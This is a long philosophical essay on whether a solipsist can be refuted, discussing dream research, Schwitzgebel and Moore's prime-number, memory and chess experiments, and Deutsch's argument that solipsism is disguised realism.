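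In their own study, Stumbrys and Daniels emailed nine lucid dreamers and nine other people a puzzle or a metaphor task each evening for ten days. They told the lucid dreamers to look in their dreams for a wise guide who could help. The guides solved one of the eleven puzzles they faced. The task was to find the missing letter in a series whose letters all look the same upside down, and a woman in the dream answered "N". The dreamer had thought of N while falling asleep, and was annoyed: "I know that she took it from me." Another lucid dreamer forgot to ask anyone about the same puzzle, but realized on waking that a character had said several times that his name was "N".

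The guides may have been better at metaphors. They offered only five, for scenes such as a lighthouse in a desert. One judge gave these an average rank of 4.0 (1 is best), compared with 9.6 for the lucid dreamers' other answers. The other judge's averages were 7.0 and 9.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judges agreed only weakly about the metaphors in general.

Tholey's dreamers also reported characters who seemed to know more than the dreamers themselves. In *Cognitive Abilities of Dream Figures in Lucid Dreams* (1983), a summary of his early results, he wrote that some characters had better verbal abilities than the dreamer. In one dream, a woman described her relationship with the dreamer as "Orlog", a word he did not recognize. He looked it up and found it was Dutch for something like "quarrel". In another, a man's girlfriend wrote "3ZWG", which meant nothing to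 him even after he woke up. About two months later, someone pointed out that it was the usual abbreviation for a three-room apartment. His real girlfriend had wanted him to move into one with her.

The dreams show that people can fail to recognize what their own minds have produced, so Ruth can't conclude that something came from outside her just because it surprises her or she doesn't understand it. The dreams don't show that a mind can produce information it never had, because the dreamers had probably seen or heard these expressions and forgotten them. A German speaker could easily come across either.

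People hear music in dreams too. One of Tholey's participants, who was lovesick, looked up at the night sky in his dream and asked for a poem. A chorus of angel-like creatures answered with a melancholy song in French, but his French was only good enough to follow the first verse. Paul McCartney has said that he woke up with the tune of "Yesterday" in his head and worried for some time that he had heard it somewhere. He had been writing songs for years, so the tune was not beyond his abilities, and a better counterexample to Popper would be someone who dreamed a tune but had never managed to write one.

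The eighteenth-century composer Giuseppe Tartini is said to have dreamt that the devil played him a violin sonata of extraordinary beauty. He tried to write it down when he woke, but thought the result far inferior. Perhaps his dreaming mind composed something better than he could manage awake. Or perhaps he only dreamt that the music was beautiful, as people sometimes dream of having a brilliant idea and wake to find it is nonsense.

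### What Ruth can learn from her own dreams

Ruth can't use any of this research as evidence against solipsism, because doing so would assume that the dreamers and the psychologists exist. She can use only the dreams she remembers. Under Schwitzgebel and Moore's rules, she could not use even those unless she had fallen asleep since starting her inquiry.

Suppose Ruth trusts her memories of the last few years. She may recall that signs in her dreams changed when she looked at them again, and that nobody in those dreams ever taught her any mathematics. While awake, she has often reread a page and found it unchanged, and she has learned a good deal from people who seemed to know more than she did. A realist can explain the difference by saying that the pages and teachers exist outside her mind. If she thinks her mind alone produces both dreams and waking life, she has to explain why her waking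 experiences are so much more stable and informative.

She could answer that a mind works badly when it is asleep. Realists believe this too, and it would explain the poor arithmetic. But she could compare waking life with what she imagines while awake. If she closes her eyes and pictures a page of the *Iliad*, she can make out a few words at most.

However, this comparison depends on which experiences Ruth counts as the work of her own mind. So far she has counted dreams and daydreams, which tend to be vague and unstable. If solipsism is true, her mind also produced everything she hears and reads, and some of that is magnificent. She can't exclude the Mass on the grounds that Bach wrote it without assuming what she is trying to prove. She can still ask why the things she makes deliberately are so much worse than the things that happen to her, but she can't infer from that difference alone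 where the Mass came from.

Popper's worry about overrating himself is also hard to settle with music. Ruth can judge only by ear that the Mass is better than her hymn tunes, and Tartini may have misjudged the music he heard in his dream. With arithmetic, she can check an answer by working it out herself. Schwitzgebel and Moore rely on tasks where success is easier to check, such as identifying prime numbers and winning at chess.

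## Three experiments designed to test solipsism

In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel spent a day trying to find out whether anything existed besides his own stream of experience. With the help of his graduate student Alan Moore, he guessed at prime numbers, memorized meaningless lists and played twenty games of chess. Schwitzgebel and Moore wrote up the results in the first person singular because the argument has to work for a single thinker who does not yet know whether anyone else exists.

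The three experiments tested narrow solipsism. Schwitzgebel kept to premises that a solipsist can accept, so he wrote about a "seeming" spreadsheet and "seeming-Alan". In each experiment, he looked for something that calculates better, remembers more or plans better than he does.

The test would need a kind of superiority that Ruth can check by reasoning. She can seem to see a sprinter overtake her even if nobody is running. Seeing a chess piece move is also only an experience, but she can work out for herself whether the move was a good one.

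### Prime numbers

Schwitzgebel set up what seemed to be an Excel spreadsheet to pick numbers between 1000 and 4000, leaving out multiples of 2, 3 and 5. He guessed whether each of 20 numbers was prime, allowing himself about two seconds per number. The spreadsheet then marked each one "prime" or "nonprime", and he worked out the answers by hand. He also ran a version with Roman numerals.

He predicted that if nothing existed except his stream of experience, the spreadsheet would do no better than his guesses.

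| Version | Guesses confirmed by hand | Spreadsheet answers confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary numerals | 11 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Roman numerals | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

If guesses and spreadsheet were equally reliable, gaps this large would arise by chance with a probability of 0.008 in the first version and 0.044 in the second. Most of his guesses felt like hunches, although 3913 struck him at once as nonprime. (It is 13 × 301.)

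The spreadsheet was right all 40 times. When Schwitzgebel went over his notes later, he found that its two apparent mistakes were his own. He had made a long division error in the first version and converted a Roman numeral incorrectly in the second.

That is more surprising for the solipsist than the comparison with his guesses suggests. He had predicted on her behalf that, apart from any lucky guesses of his, the labels would have nothing to do with which numbers were prime, as one might expect in a dream. Of the 800 numbers the spreadsheet could have picked, 382 are prime, so a label unrelated to primeness would be right about half the time. The chance of 40 such labels all being right is about one in a trillion.

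*The External World* (2011), a blog post, describes an earlier, less well-designed trial in which 13 of Schwitzgebel's 20 guesses were right, while the spreadsheet got all 20 right. The trial left out only multiples of 2 and 5, and just four of the 20 numbers were prime, so a screen that always showed "nonprime" would have scored 16 and also beaten Schwitzgebel. The later experiment left out multiples of 3 as well, which made primes about as common as nonprimes, so always showing "nonprime" would be right only about half the time.

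### Why a slow check is enough

The test needs a question that Ruth can answer with several minutes of division but not in two seconds, such as whether 2837 is prime. When the word "prime" appears next to the number on the screen, she can confirm by her own reasoning an answer that she could not have produced when it appeared. If she had no way of working out the answer, the word would be no evidence of superior ability. Asking a mathematician would not help, because she does not yet know whether mathematicians exist. If she could tell at a glance that the number is prime, she would learn nothing from the screen.

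For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the spreadsheet really calculates or only displays symbols that its designers meant people to read as calculations. Schwitzgebel and Moore point out that in either case something can identify primes better than Schwitzgebel's conscious mind can.

Schwitzgebel's arithmetic mistakes also support his case. A solipsist might have suggested that a law of experience makes the words on the screen match whatever he later works out on paper. But his working disagreed with the screen twice, and both times the screen was correct. She could still say that the law matches the screen to his final, corrected answer, though such a law would be odd.

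### A test in *Solaris*

Schwitzgebel and Moore discovered late in their work that the novelist Stanisław Lem had imagined a similar test in *Solaris* (1961). Kris Kelvin, a psychologist on a space station, has seen things so strange that he suspects he has gone mad. He thinks of questioning his colleagues, but people in dreams also give answers that the dreamer did not foresee. He thinks of taking a drug that causes visions, but he might imagine both the drug and its effects.

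Finally he asks a satellite for its orbital figures to five decimal places. He hides the printout in a drawer unread and spends more than an hour calculating them himself. *Proof that the external world exists* (2014), a blog post that quotes the passage, gives his reasoning. His brain might be unhinged, but it could not secretly do several months' worth of calculations, so if the figures match, the station's computer exists and he is not delirious. The figures agree to the fourth decimal place, as he expected. In the drawer he also finds hurried sums by someone who has already tried almost the same experiment.

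Kelvin's check is weaker than Schwitzgebel's because Kelvin does his own calculation with the help of the station's giant computer, while Schwitzgebel did every step of his division himself. If Kelvin is imagining the computer, both sets of figures come from his imagination and might agree for that reason, even if both are wrong.

A reader of the blog post objected on different grounds that the ocean on Lem's planet, which creates convincing copies of people, could also change the figures on both sheets as Kelvin compares them. A solipsist could not use this objection, since the ocean exists outside Kelvin's mind, but she could say, without giving a reason, that the figures only seem to match. Schwitzgebel would have the same difficulty if he could not trust his memory of what the screen had shown. He sets such doubts aside during the experiment because they would undermine any inquiry, including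 a solipsist's.

### Lists that outlast memory

For the second experiment, Moore read 20 three-digit numbers aloud twice. Schwitzgebel recalled as many as he could and then tried to pick out the original 20 from a list of 40. They repeated this with 20 sets of three letters, adding a two-minute delay to make it harder. At the end, Moore showed him what he said were the original lists.

Schwitzgebel reasoned that if solipsism is true, only his own memory connects the lists at the end with those at the beginning, so they should match only by chance where his memory had failed. According to Moore, he recalled 7 of the numbers and 8 of the letter sets, with no false memories. He picked out 14 of the numbers and 18 of the letter sets.

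These scores do not show that the lists stayed the same. If Ruth has forgotten 13 numbers and someone shows her a list with 13 different numbers in their place, she can't tell whether they are the ones she heard. A dream could supply any numbers along with a feeling that they are familiar.

To close this loophole, Moore had generated each list by a rule that he kept to himself until the end. The numbers were the decimal expansion of 1/2012 without its initial zeros. It runs 497017892…, so the list began 497, 017, 892. The letters came from Martin Luther King's most famous speech, with every other letter left out, so "I have a dream" became IAE, DEM. Schwitzgebel checked by hand that both of the lists in front of him followed their rules. For the numbers, he could then argue as follows:

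1. I remember seven numbers from the list I heard.
2. All seven are among the first 20 that 1/2012 produces.
3. That would be an extraordinary coincidence unless the list I heard came from 1/2012.
4. So the 13 numbers I forgot also came from 1/2012, and they are the ones I now see.

Something therefore preserved the forgotten numbers, or at least the fraction that generates them, while they were out of his mind.

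Schwitzgebel (2011) had tried this method the year before, using letters from "Take Me Out to the Ball Game" in reverse order. He worried that his knowledge of the song might not be stable either, and that perhaps his mind had made up the words just then and they only seemed familiar. He added a list of numbers because he could check those by arithmetic, without relying on a song.

In that trial the arithmetic check failed at first. Moore said that the numbers came from 1/1939, in honor of the year G. E. Moore gave his lecture on the external world. Schwitzgebel did the long division, and the digits stopped matching at the seventh decimal place. On a hunch he tried 1/1938, which matched to the sixtieth. His co-author Moore later confirmed using that fraction.

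The episode shows that a false rule can fail the test. But Schwitzgebel rescued his result by looking for another rule, which raises the question of how easily one could find a rule to fit any list.

### The chance of a false match

The argument fails if many simple rules would each produce a list containing the seven remembered numbers. The rule that Moore announced might then fit by accident, and would not be evidence about the forgotten numbers. In a footnote, Schwitzgebel and Moore put the chance of an accidental match at about one in a million, assuming 1,000 equally likely three-digit numbers and a billion rules that Moore might have used.

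Their figure is wrong for two reasons. First, they multiply (1/1000)⁷ by the number of ways to choose 7 places out of 20, which they give as about a million. The correct number is 77,520. Correcting only this error would make an accidental match less likely, at about 1 in 13 million.

The other mistake matters more. Their formula counts a match only if a number has the same place on both lists. Schwitzgebel needed only to remember the numbers, not where they came. With one rule in mind, the first number he remembers has 20 chances in 1,000 of being on that rule's list, the second has 19 in 999, and so on:

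(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15 × 14) / (1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 × 995 × 994) ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹³

That is 4 in 10 trillion for a single rule. With a billion rules to choose from, the chance that at least one fits is about 1 in 2,500, which is 400 times the published figure. The eight letter sets are a better test, because each further match makes a chance fit much less likely.

| Number of possible rules | Seven numbers match by accident | Eight letter sets match by accident |
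|---|---|---|
| Ten thousand | 1 in 250 million | 1 in 19 billion |
| One billion | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 190,000 |
| One trillion | 1 in 3 | 1 in 190 |

So the argument still works after the correction, but it depends more on how many rules one allows. A billion is probably a high estimate for the numbers, since there were only 9,000 candidates if the rule had to be 1 divided by a four-digit number. But in the 2011 trial, Schwitzgebel allowed for a trillion possible texts, and with a trillion number rules the seven numbers would be almost no evidence. In that trial he relied on ten items from each list that he felt sure he recognized, and an accidental match on ten items is far less likely than on seven.

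A solipsist also cannot easily explain the match as an accident by pointing to a billion possible rules. Even if one of them fit by accident, something would have to find it among the others before it could turn up in the conversation. Schwitzgebel was not aware of any such search. If it happened anyway, something outside his conscious mind carried it out, and narrow solipsism is false. A solipsist does better to say that a law of experience produced the match, because the probability of an accidental match then doesn't matter.

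### Twenty games of chess

Schwitzgebel believed he was bad at chess, and Moore had described himself as good. They played 20 games with about five seconds for each move. If nothing in the universe played chess better than Schwitzgebel, and he put all his conscious effort into one side, he should not lose more often than chance would allow.

He lost 17 games, won two and had one stalemate. If the two players were equal, he would do at least this badly in the 19 decisive games about once in 2,700 attempts. Assuming equal players is generous to solipsism, because if no mind had been choosing the opposing moves, one might have expected them to be much worse than his.

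Here too Schwitzgebel could check the result, because a player who did not see a checkmate coming can still confirm it by the rules. Many of Moore's moves also surprised him, and he appreciated their strength only afterwards. The argument would still hold if a chess program had made the moves, because it requires only that something plays better than his conscious mind.

A solipsist may ask whether Schwitzgebel wanted to lose, since he hoped to show that an external world exists. If he lost on purpose, his losses would not be evidence of a skilled opponent. Schwitzgebel and Moore answer that an unconscious wish to lose would itself refute narrow solipsism. Schwitzgebel should have been able to notice a conscious wish to lose, but he instead noticed a desire to win as many games as he could. In the memory tests he had a further reason to try hard, because he did not want any readers who might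 exist to think him forgetful.

A solipsist could also say the skill was conscious but at the edge of attention. People who play both sides of a chessboard sometimes surprise themselves by finding an attack for White that they overlooked when playing Black. But someone who hasn't been attending to the pressure of her shoes can usually notice it as soon as she tries. If Schwitzgebel's mind contained a chess strategy that no effort of attention could reveal, it is hard to see what would make it conscious. An unconscious strategy would refute narrow solipsism, though a wide solipsist could accept it. In a comment on *Is solipsism simple* (2012), Schwitzgebel wrote that the external world "follows soon enough" once we accept an unconscious mind, but he did not explain how there.

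### Laws that act on unrecognized meanings

A narrow solipsist who accepts the results can say that one experience led directly to another. Perhaps seeing "2837" in one column leads to seeing "prime" in the next, as seeing a bright red light leads to a green afterimage, and this law could hold even if Ruth doesn't know it.

*The External World* answers that the two laws would differ in kind. The law of afterimages connects one color with another, and both are directly experienced. The spreadsheet law would connect a word with a fact about what a numeral means, which Schwitzgebel was not aware of when the word appeared. Numerals for primes don't look alike. "1867" and "3023" are both prime, but "1867" looks more like "1387", which is 19 × 73. The Roman numeral MMCCCXXXIII (2333) is also prime and looks like none of them. In a 2022 manuscript of a later version, Schwitzgebel accidentally wrote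 1367 in place of 1387 and still labelled it nonprime, although 1367 is prime. The mistake shows how little a numeral's appearance reveals about whether the number is prime.

Ruth can reply that her law need only mention the shapes of the numerals, not their meanings, because whether a number is prime depends only on its digits. The law could be a table listing the 800 numerals that might have appeared, with the right word next to each, and a second table for the Roman numerals. However, it would be extremely long, and nothing would explain why its entries agreed with the results of division. Without these tables, she needs a law that makes the screen show "prime" whenever the marks stand for a prime in some system of numerals. Schwitzgebel and Moore think such a law is too complex and arbitrary to be fundamental.

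They note that ordinary psychology also contains laws about meaning. For example, an advertisement may remind someone of an event only distantly connected with the product, before she realizes what the connection is. They say that realists expect to explain this by what happens in the brain. A narrow solipsist cannot appeal to a brain, so she would have to treat the connection between meanings as a basic fact.

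In chess, she would need a law that connects each of Ruth's moves with a strong reply. But a strong reply, unlike a prime number, has no short description, because its strength depends on the whole position and on what could happen several moves later. So a law that merely connects experiences would have to include the kind of analysis a chess player does.

### Causes that run backwards or skip a gap

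A stranger possible explanation of the memory test is that Schwitzgebel invented the rule only when Moore seemed to announce it, and that this invention caused him, backward in time, to have heard the right numbers. Schwitzgebel and Moore admit that this would explain everything neatly, but they think assuming backward causation is a desperate move for someone who claims to follow ordinary scientific standards.

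A solipsist might say that hearing the list caused him to see the same list later, with nothing preserving it in between. Schwitzgebel and Moore object that this cause would have to act across a gap in time and produce a visual experience from an auditory one. It would also have to act on features he did not recognize, such as the first 60 digits of 1/2012 after the zeros.

A narrow solipsist already needs gaps, so the objection to them is weaker than it looks. Suppose Ruth hears the number 497, thinks about other things, and recalls it a minute later. On her view, no hidden store held the number in the meantime, so the earlier experience must have acted directly on the later one. If she accepts this for the seven numbers that Schwitzgebel recalled, she can accept it for the other thirteen. She might add that he had not entirely lost those thirteen, since he recognized 14 of the 20 when he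 saw them again. By that standard, he had forgotten only six numbers and two letter sets.

The solipsist still has to explain why the thirteen numbers reappeared on Moore's list but not when Schwitzgebel tried to recall them. Schwitzgebel and Moore make this point about King's speech. A mind could reproduce the letters exactly yet fail when it consciously tried to, but they think a solipsist would more naturally expect her experience to be no more stable than her memory.

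### Whether he could have dreamt it

Schwitzgebel might have dreamt of the chess master, since people do dream of losing at chess. He and Moore reply that such dreams are vague about the moves or contain moves that make no sense. Similarly, someone might dream of proving Fermat's last theorem without the dream containing a proof, or of discovering a whole number between 5 and 6 without noticing anything odd. If a dream did contain high-level chess, some unconscious part of the dreamer would have to be good at chess, and narrow solipsism would again be false.

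A solipsist may go further and say that he only thought the moves were good, as a dreamer thinks her nonsense is a proof. But if his judgment was so poor that he could not recognize a checkmate or do division, he could not trust his reasoning about anything. Schwitzgebel and Moore regard such doubt about one's own reasoning as a different and more general kind of doubt.

Their answer relies on evidence that their own rules exclude. Schwitzgebel may use only memories formed since the inquiry began, but he describes dreams from what he seems to remember of them, and he did not sleep during the experiments. He could instead rely on what he can imagine now. He reports that he can easily imagine losing many games, but cannot imagine the particular moves with which an expert would beat him. This supports his claim that his conscious mind did not invent the moves, but it does not show that nothing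 like them could occur in a dream.

Finally, a solipsist could say that the regularity in the results has no explanation. Schwitzgebel and Moore ask why anyone would give up so soon when an explanation is available. She might object that their explanation adds a new kind of thing to the universe. They accept this, but they designed the experiments to provide patterns that are harder to leave unexplained than the match between how a ball looks and how it feels.

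Schwitzgebel also knew roughly how the tests would turn out when he wrote down what solipsism predicts. To fit the whole inquiry into a single day, he had drafted most of the text in advance, using made-up results based on earlier trials. This would matter a good deal if a solipsist had expected different results, but it matters less if, like Ruth, she cannot say beforehand what she expects.

### The later version

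Schwitzgebel revised the paper for *The Weirdness of the World* but kept the same data and mistaken estimate of the probability of an accidental match. He joked that he had run the experiments in 2012 and perhaps should repeat them to refresh his confidence.

Schwitzgebel explains the memory test more fully in the revised version, using the example of 1/6796, which begins .000147145379. If someone remembers 147, 145 and 379, and the list she sees later also contains only numbers from this fraction, both lists almost certainly came from it. He also states one of his assumptions more accurately. In the paper he set aside unusual doubts about "short-term memory", but comparing results across a whole day requires longer-lasting memory, and in the later version he refers to "medium-term memory".

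Both versions conclude that the external world exists and, tentatively, that Moore does too. Both leave open what the external world is like. It could be material, divine, an evil demon or an unconscious part of Schwitzgebel himself, so long as it can contain intelligence. The later version adds that the external world can keep some of its properties for a few hours. In it, Schwitzgebel also warns philosophers who hope to rebuild the rest of the ordinary world step by step from such a result. He found even this much hard to establish, and he doubts that his experience could support much more.

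He and Moore also noticed that all their best tests set him against another intelligence or a device made by one. They were not sure whether this was an accident. It may be because the tests need a slow check, in which Ruth confirms that something found the right answer before she could have. Calculators and chess players are good at questions with right answers. Mountains don't answer questions, so if the world contained only Ruth and some mountains, she could not use the prime or chess tests to discover them.

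Moore could not use the chess test either. In a note to the paper, he agreed that he himself exists but said it was unclear whether he should accept that Schwitzgebel does. In the universe of the experiments he was "some sort of chess-playing god", and nothing he met there played better than he did. In the later version, he suggested that they switch roles for a while.

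## Deutsch's argument that solipsism is realism under another name

If Ruth repeated Schwitzgebel's experiments and lost at chess as often as he did, she could still be a wide solipsist. She could say that an unconscious part of her mind chose the winning moves, recognized the primes and remembered the numbers she forgot. The example of the dreamer whose brother was better at division than he was gives her some support. She could also attribute Bach's music, the cat's appetite and the Alps to the same unconscious part of her mind.

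Many people find this incredible. *Quantum Physics and Reality* (2011), for example, argues that something must be resisting us, because experiments keep disproving ingenious and elegant theories. It is logically possible that this something is also us, but the paper calls the idea "hardly conceivable". Ruth can answer that she can conceive of it. Deutsch gives a better reply in *The Fabric of Reality*. He supposes that she is right and asks how her view then differs from realism.

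### A self with an outer region

Deutsch starts with a joke about a professor who lectures in defence of solipsism. Afterwards, several students shake his hand and tell him that they agreed with every word. The professor is delighted, because he seldom meets fellow solipsists. But if the students accept his theory that only he exists, they must think that they don't exist, and if each concludes instead that only she exists, they all disagree with him.

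The joke shows that a solipsist can't convert anyone, but not that she is wrong. Deutsch's professor replies that he was answering objections to clarify his own ideas, not to persuade anyone, since nobody else exists. The objections, he says, come from dream-people who behave as if they disagreed with him.

Deutsch then asks where the objections come from. Suppose Ruth's friend raises one that had never occurred to her. If by "myself" she means only the thoughts and feelings she is aware of, then whatever came up with the objection is not part of her, so something besides her exists. She can avoid this conclusion by saying that her unconscious mind came up with the objection. But then her friend and everyone else she has argued with are parts of her mind. Nearly all of them reject solipsism, so Deutsch remarks that she could hardly call herself wholly a solipsist.

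The solipsist's mind would also have what Deutsch calls an outer region, containing whatever corresponds to cats, oceans and stars. If she studied this region, she would find that it seems to obey the laws in her physics textbooks. It would be far more complex than the part she is aware of, and have more measurable quantities "by a literally astronomical factor". She could not dismiss any of it as unreal, because she believes her own mind is real. She also could not object to studying it with telescopes, because on her view that is a kind of introspection.

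| Realist's description | Wide solipsist's description |
|---|---|
| Ruth's friend | a part of Ruth's mind that argues with her |
| a planet | a planet-like thought |
| the laws of physics | the laws of the outer region of Ruth's mind |
| looking through a telescope | introspection |

Deutsch concludes that solipsism is "just realism disguised and weighed down by additional unnecessary assumptions". In a comment on *Is solipsism simple*, a reader makes a similar point about Russell's cat, asking what the "cash value" is of saying that the cat isn't really there if it still gets hungrier when nobody is looking.

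The extra assumptions may be fewer than Deutsch thinks. He says a solipsist must believe in inexplicable processes that give her the illusion of an external world. But realists already believe that light, eyes and nerves produce the experience of seeing a cat, and Ruth can rename these along with everything else. She then only has to add that all of it belongs to one mind. This makes her theory slightly longer, and hardly longer at all on some measures, but it doesn't explain anything that physics leaves unexplained.

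### A theory that needs its rival

If solipsism and realism differ only in their names for things, Ruth might claim that realism is solipsism in disguise. Deutsch uses an example from astronomy to argue that the comparison isn't symmetrical.

In 1633 the Inquisition forced Galileo to renounce the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. The Church had no objection to astronomers using the theory to make predictions, as long as they did not claim it was true. According to Deutsch, someone who took this position seriously would have to believe that the Earth stands still and that the planets follow complicated paths which look, from the Earth, just as they would if the Earth and planets all orbited the Sun. No observation from the Earth could distinguish this from Galileo's theory.

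But suppose someone asks why Mars sometimes appears to stop and go backwards. Galileo can answer that the Earth is overtaking it. A defender of what Deutsch calls the Inquisition's theory can say only that this is how Mars would look if Galileo were right. People therefore have to learn Galileo's theory to understand the Inquisition's, but not the other way around. Deutsch thinks solipsism depends on realism in the same way, because a solipsist like Ruth has to think about planets to work out what her planet-like thoughts will do next.

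However, a theory can match its rival's predictions without borrowing its explanations. In the 1580s the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe proposed that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. His system gives the planets the same apparent motions as a Sun-centered one, and astronomers can calculate those motions without pretending that the Earth moves. Astronomers eventually rejected it for other reasons, including its poor fit with Newton's physics. To escape Deutsch's comparison, Ruth would need a solipsistic counterpart to Tycho's system. Its laws about minds would not mention stones or planets but would still imply that she will have experiences of them, and the wide solipsist in Deutsch's argument has no such laws.

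### Johnson's stone

After church one day in 1763, Samuel Johnson and his friend James Boswell discussed Berkeley's theory that matter does not exist. Boswell said that they were sure it was false, but nobody could refute it. Johnson kicked a large stone so hard that he rebounded from it, and said, "I refute it thus."

In *Realism's Kick*, Massin (2020) reports the usual verdict that Johnson missed the point because Berkeley never denied that stones feel solid. Ruth doesn't deny it either. If she kicked the stone, the sight of it, the thud and the pain in her toe would all be experiences.

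Deutsch thinks Johnson was asking why his foot rebounded from the stone. If Johnson had felt a rebound every time he stretched out his leg, he might reasonably have attributed it to his leg or his mind. But he felt it only when the stone was in the way, and that depended on whether someone had moved it. Any explanation of the rebound therefore has to describe what the stone was doing. A solipsist can call it a dream-stone, but otherwise her explanation will be the same as the realist's. If Johnson had only imagined the stone, his imagination was "a vast, complex, autonomous universe".

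Deutsch is wrong to call Berkeley's theory solipsistic, because Berkeley believed in God and other minds. The demand for an explanation works better against Ruth than against Berkeley, who could answer that God gave Johnson the sensation of a rebound.

Deutsch uses the story to introduce a test of whether something is real: "if something can kick back, it exists". Something can pass this test without being literally kicked. Galileo could not touch the planets, but their light affected his eyes in ways that he could explain only if the planets were real.

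How hard something kicks back doesn't matter either. Someone who dreams of terrifying monsters has no reason to believe in them when she wakes up, if she can explain them well enough as products of her own mind. But if she feels a slight pain in her shoulder in a busy street and then sees an airgun pellet rolling along the pavement, she may reasonably conclude that somebody shot her, even if she never finds out who.

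The test is also more demanding than it sounds. Someone might say that the planets move as if angels were pushing them, so angels exist. Deutsch replies that this doesn't explain why the angels push the planets along these orbits instead of others. Similarly, if Ruth's unconscious mind produces the stone, she still has to explain why a mind would behave so much like a stone.

### Mirrors and planetariums

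A reflection is as detailed as the thing it reflects, but nobody thinks there is a second room behind the mirror. Deutsch therefore says we should regard something as real if, according to the simplest explanation, it is both complex and *autonomous*, meaning that its complexity does not come from somewhere else. A reflection is not autonomous, because all its complexity comes from the room in front of the mirror. We can explain the reflection by explaining that room and how mirrors work.

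Deutsch contrasts this with the idea that the Earth is inside a giant planetarium that shows us a false solar system. The planetarium would also have to return our radar signals, capture our astronauts and send them home with moon rock and false memories. We would have to explain how the planetarium works, and we would still have to explain how the solar system it displays works.

A solipsist may call Russell's hungry cat a projection of herself. If her world were such a projection, its complexity would come from her, and she could explain it without a real cat. But her experience includes numbers she could not recognize as prime at a glance and chess moves she could not have found. If she says that her unconscious mind already contains all this, she must explain how that part of her mind works as well as how the cats and chess players in it behave.

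### How much computation an illusion would take

Deutsch next restates his test in terms of computation. Computer scientists measure how complex a piece of information is by the resources a computer would need to reproduce it, such as the length of the program, the number of steps or the amount of memory. If Johnson rebounded every time he extended his leg, a very simple program could reproduce his experience: *if the leg is extended, produce a rebound*. But a program for a realistic stone would have to keep track of where the stone is, how heavy it is, how firmly it sits in the ground and whether someone has just kicked it away. In Deutsch's final version of the test, a thing is real if it would take a substantial amount of computation to give us the illusion that it is real.

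Deutsch doesn't say which measure of computation to use, and different measures can give different results. A machine could play back a recording of every sensation Ruth will ever have, in order, with very little computation and without ever working out where a stone is. But the recording would be enormous, so the illusion would be complex if we count the length of the program and simple if we count the steps at each moment. Deutsch could reasonably ask how the recording came to contain just the sensations that a stone would cause, but he would again be demanding an explanation, and the amount of computation alone does not settle the matter.

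A complex response also does not show what is responding. Deutsch imagines Johnson trying his test in a flight simulator, where he opens the throttle and feels the engine's thrust. Although the simulator contains no engine, Deutsch says Johnson would still be right to conclude that something real outside him was responding, because a computer was calculating what an engine would do.

Deutsch also uses the test to argue for parallel universes. The physicist David Bohm devised a theory that makes the same predictions as quantum theory but describes a single universe, in which a kind of wave accompanies every photon. Deutsch says Bohm's theory contains parallel universes anyway, because calculating what the wave does takes the same computations as calculating what happens in those universes. A follower of Bohm could answer that the wave may be as complicated as many universes without containing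 any people. Ruth could similarly say that her unconscious mind works out everything her friend would say and do, but nobody besides her feels anything.

### Refutation or renaming

Deutsch accepts that solipsism is logically consistent. He claims to refute solipsism and related doctrines "simply by taking them seriously as explanations". He also writes that an assertion nobody can defend might still be true. So even if his argument succeeds, it shows that solipsism is a bad explanation, not that it is impossible.

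*Solipsism for everyone* (McCarty 2020) argues that no valid deduction from premises a committed solipsist accepts can refute her. McCarty uses formal logic to show how closely her theories can follow a realist's. He gives her an ordinary language, in which she can say "it appears to me that John is tall", and a solipsistic one, in which "John is tall" is true exactly when that ordinary sentence is true. Using translations like this, he shows that every axiomatic theory of a certain strict solipsistic kind closely matches one that isn't solipsistic.

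McCarty's solipsist does disagree with realists, even though her language looks like Deutsch's renaming. In her language, if two things appear the same to her in every respect, they are one thing. A realist can believe in a liquid that seems exactly like water to Ruth but has a different chemical composition. McCarty's solipsist has to deny that it exists, because for her nothing is hidden behind appearances. A wide solipsist can't rely on this difference, because the unconscious part of her mind might contain two liquids that seem the same to her. So the more Ruth puts into her unconscious mind to explain her experience, the less she disagrees with realists.

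Ruth and realists may still disagree about feelings. When Ruth's friend stubs his toe, realists normally believe that he is in pain. Ruth might say that nobody feels this pain. That would be a real disagreement, and her friend's complex, autonomous behavior does not settle it. Or she might say that a part of her mind feels the pain although she is not aware of it. In that case, someone other than the person Ruth calls "I" is in pain, and most people would call that someone another mind.

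They could also disagree about what will happen when Ruth dies. A realist expects the stone to remain, while Ruth may think it will vanish along with her mind. Deutsch's argument gives her no explanation of why it should vanish, but her prediction differs from the realist's in more than vocabulary.

### A solipsist who wants no explanation

A solipsist might complain that Deutsch begs the question by assuming that she has to explain anything. He answers that solipsists already look for the best explanation when they reason about their own minds, and refuse to do so only when they reason about anything else. He compares them to creationists who believe that the universe began six thousand years ago with misleading evidence of earlier events. A wide solipsist who infers an unconscious chess player from its moves is looking for an explanation, so she can't object when Deutsch asks whether hers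 is a good one.

Deutsch claims that if a source of ideas behaves as if it were independent of the solipsist, then it is independent. A narrow solipsist can object that the ideas have no source. When her friend raises an unexpected argument, she says that she heard some words and that nothing produced them.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) says that denying a regularity has an explanation is like watching a conjuring trick and calling it actual magic. This is unlikely to worry someone who thinks that realists also accept some basic laws without explanation. Deutsch's better point is that, without an explanation, she can't tell what will happen when circumstances change. Someone who has often seen a conjurer make balls disappear from under cups can predict that it will happen again, but unless she knows how the trick works, she can't tell whether it would work with lighted candles.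 Similarly, after kicking a stone many times, Ruth can predict what she will feel if she kicks it again. But if someone seems to have glued it to the ground, she has to think about what glue does to stones before she can predict what she will feel.

Deutsch also imagines an ancient astronomer who realizes that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. The theory implies that the seasons are reversed in the far south, which the astronomer finds absurd. He could say that the theory gives the right dates for the part of the world he knows, and that the seasons come at the same times everywhere else. This would fit everything he has seen. But if the tilt doesn't affect the seasons in the south, it can't be what causes them at home, so he no longer has an explanation of the seasons he has experienced. Ruth is in the same position if she uses her friend's beliefs about cats to predict what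 she will see but denies that there are any cats, because she also gives up his explanation of what she saw yesterday.

None of this shows that a narrow solipsist is wrong. Her experiences may follow rules that have no explanation, and she may be lucky enough to guess them.

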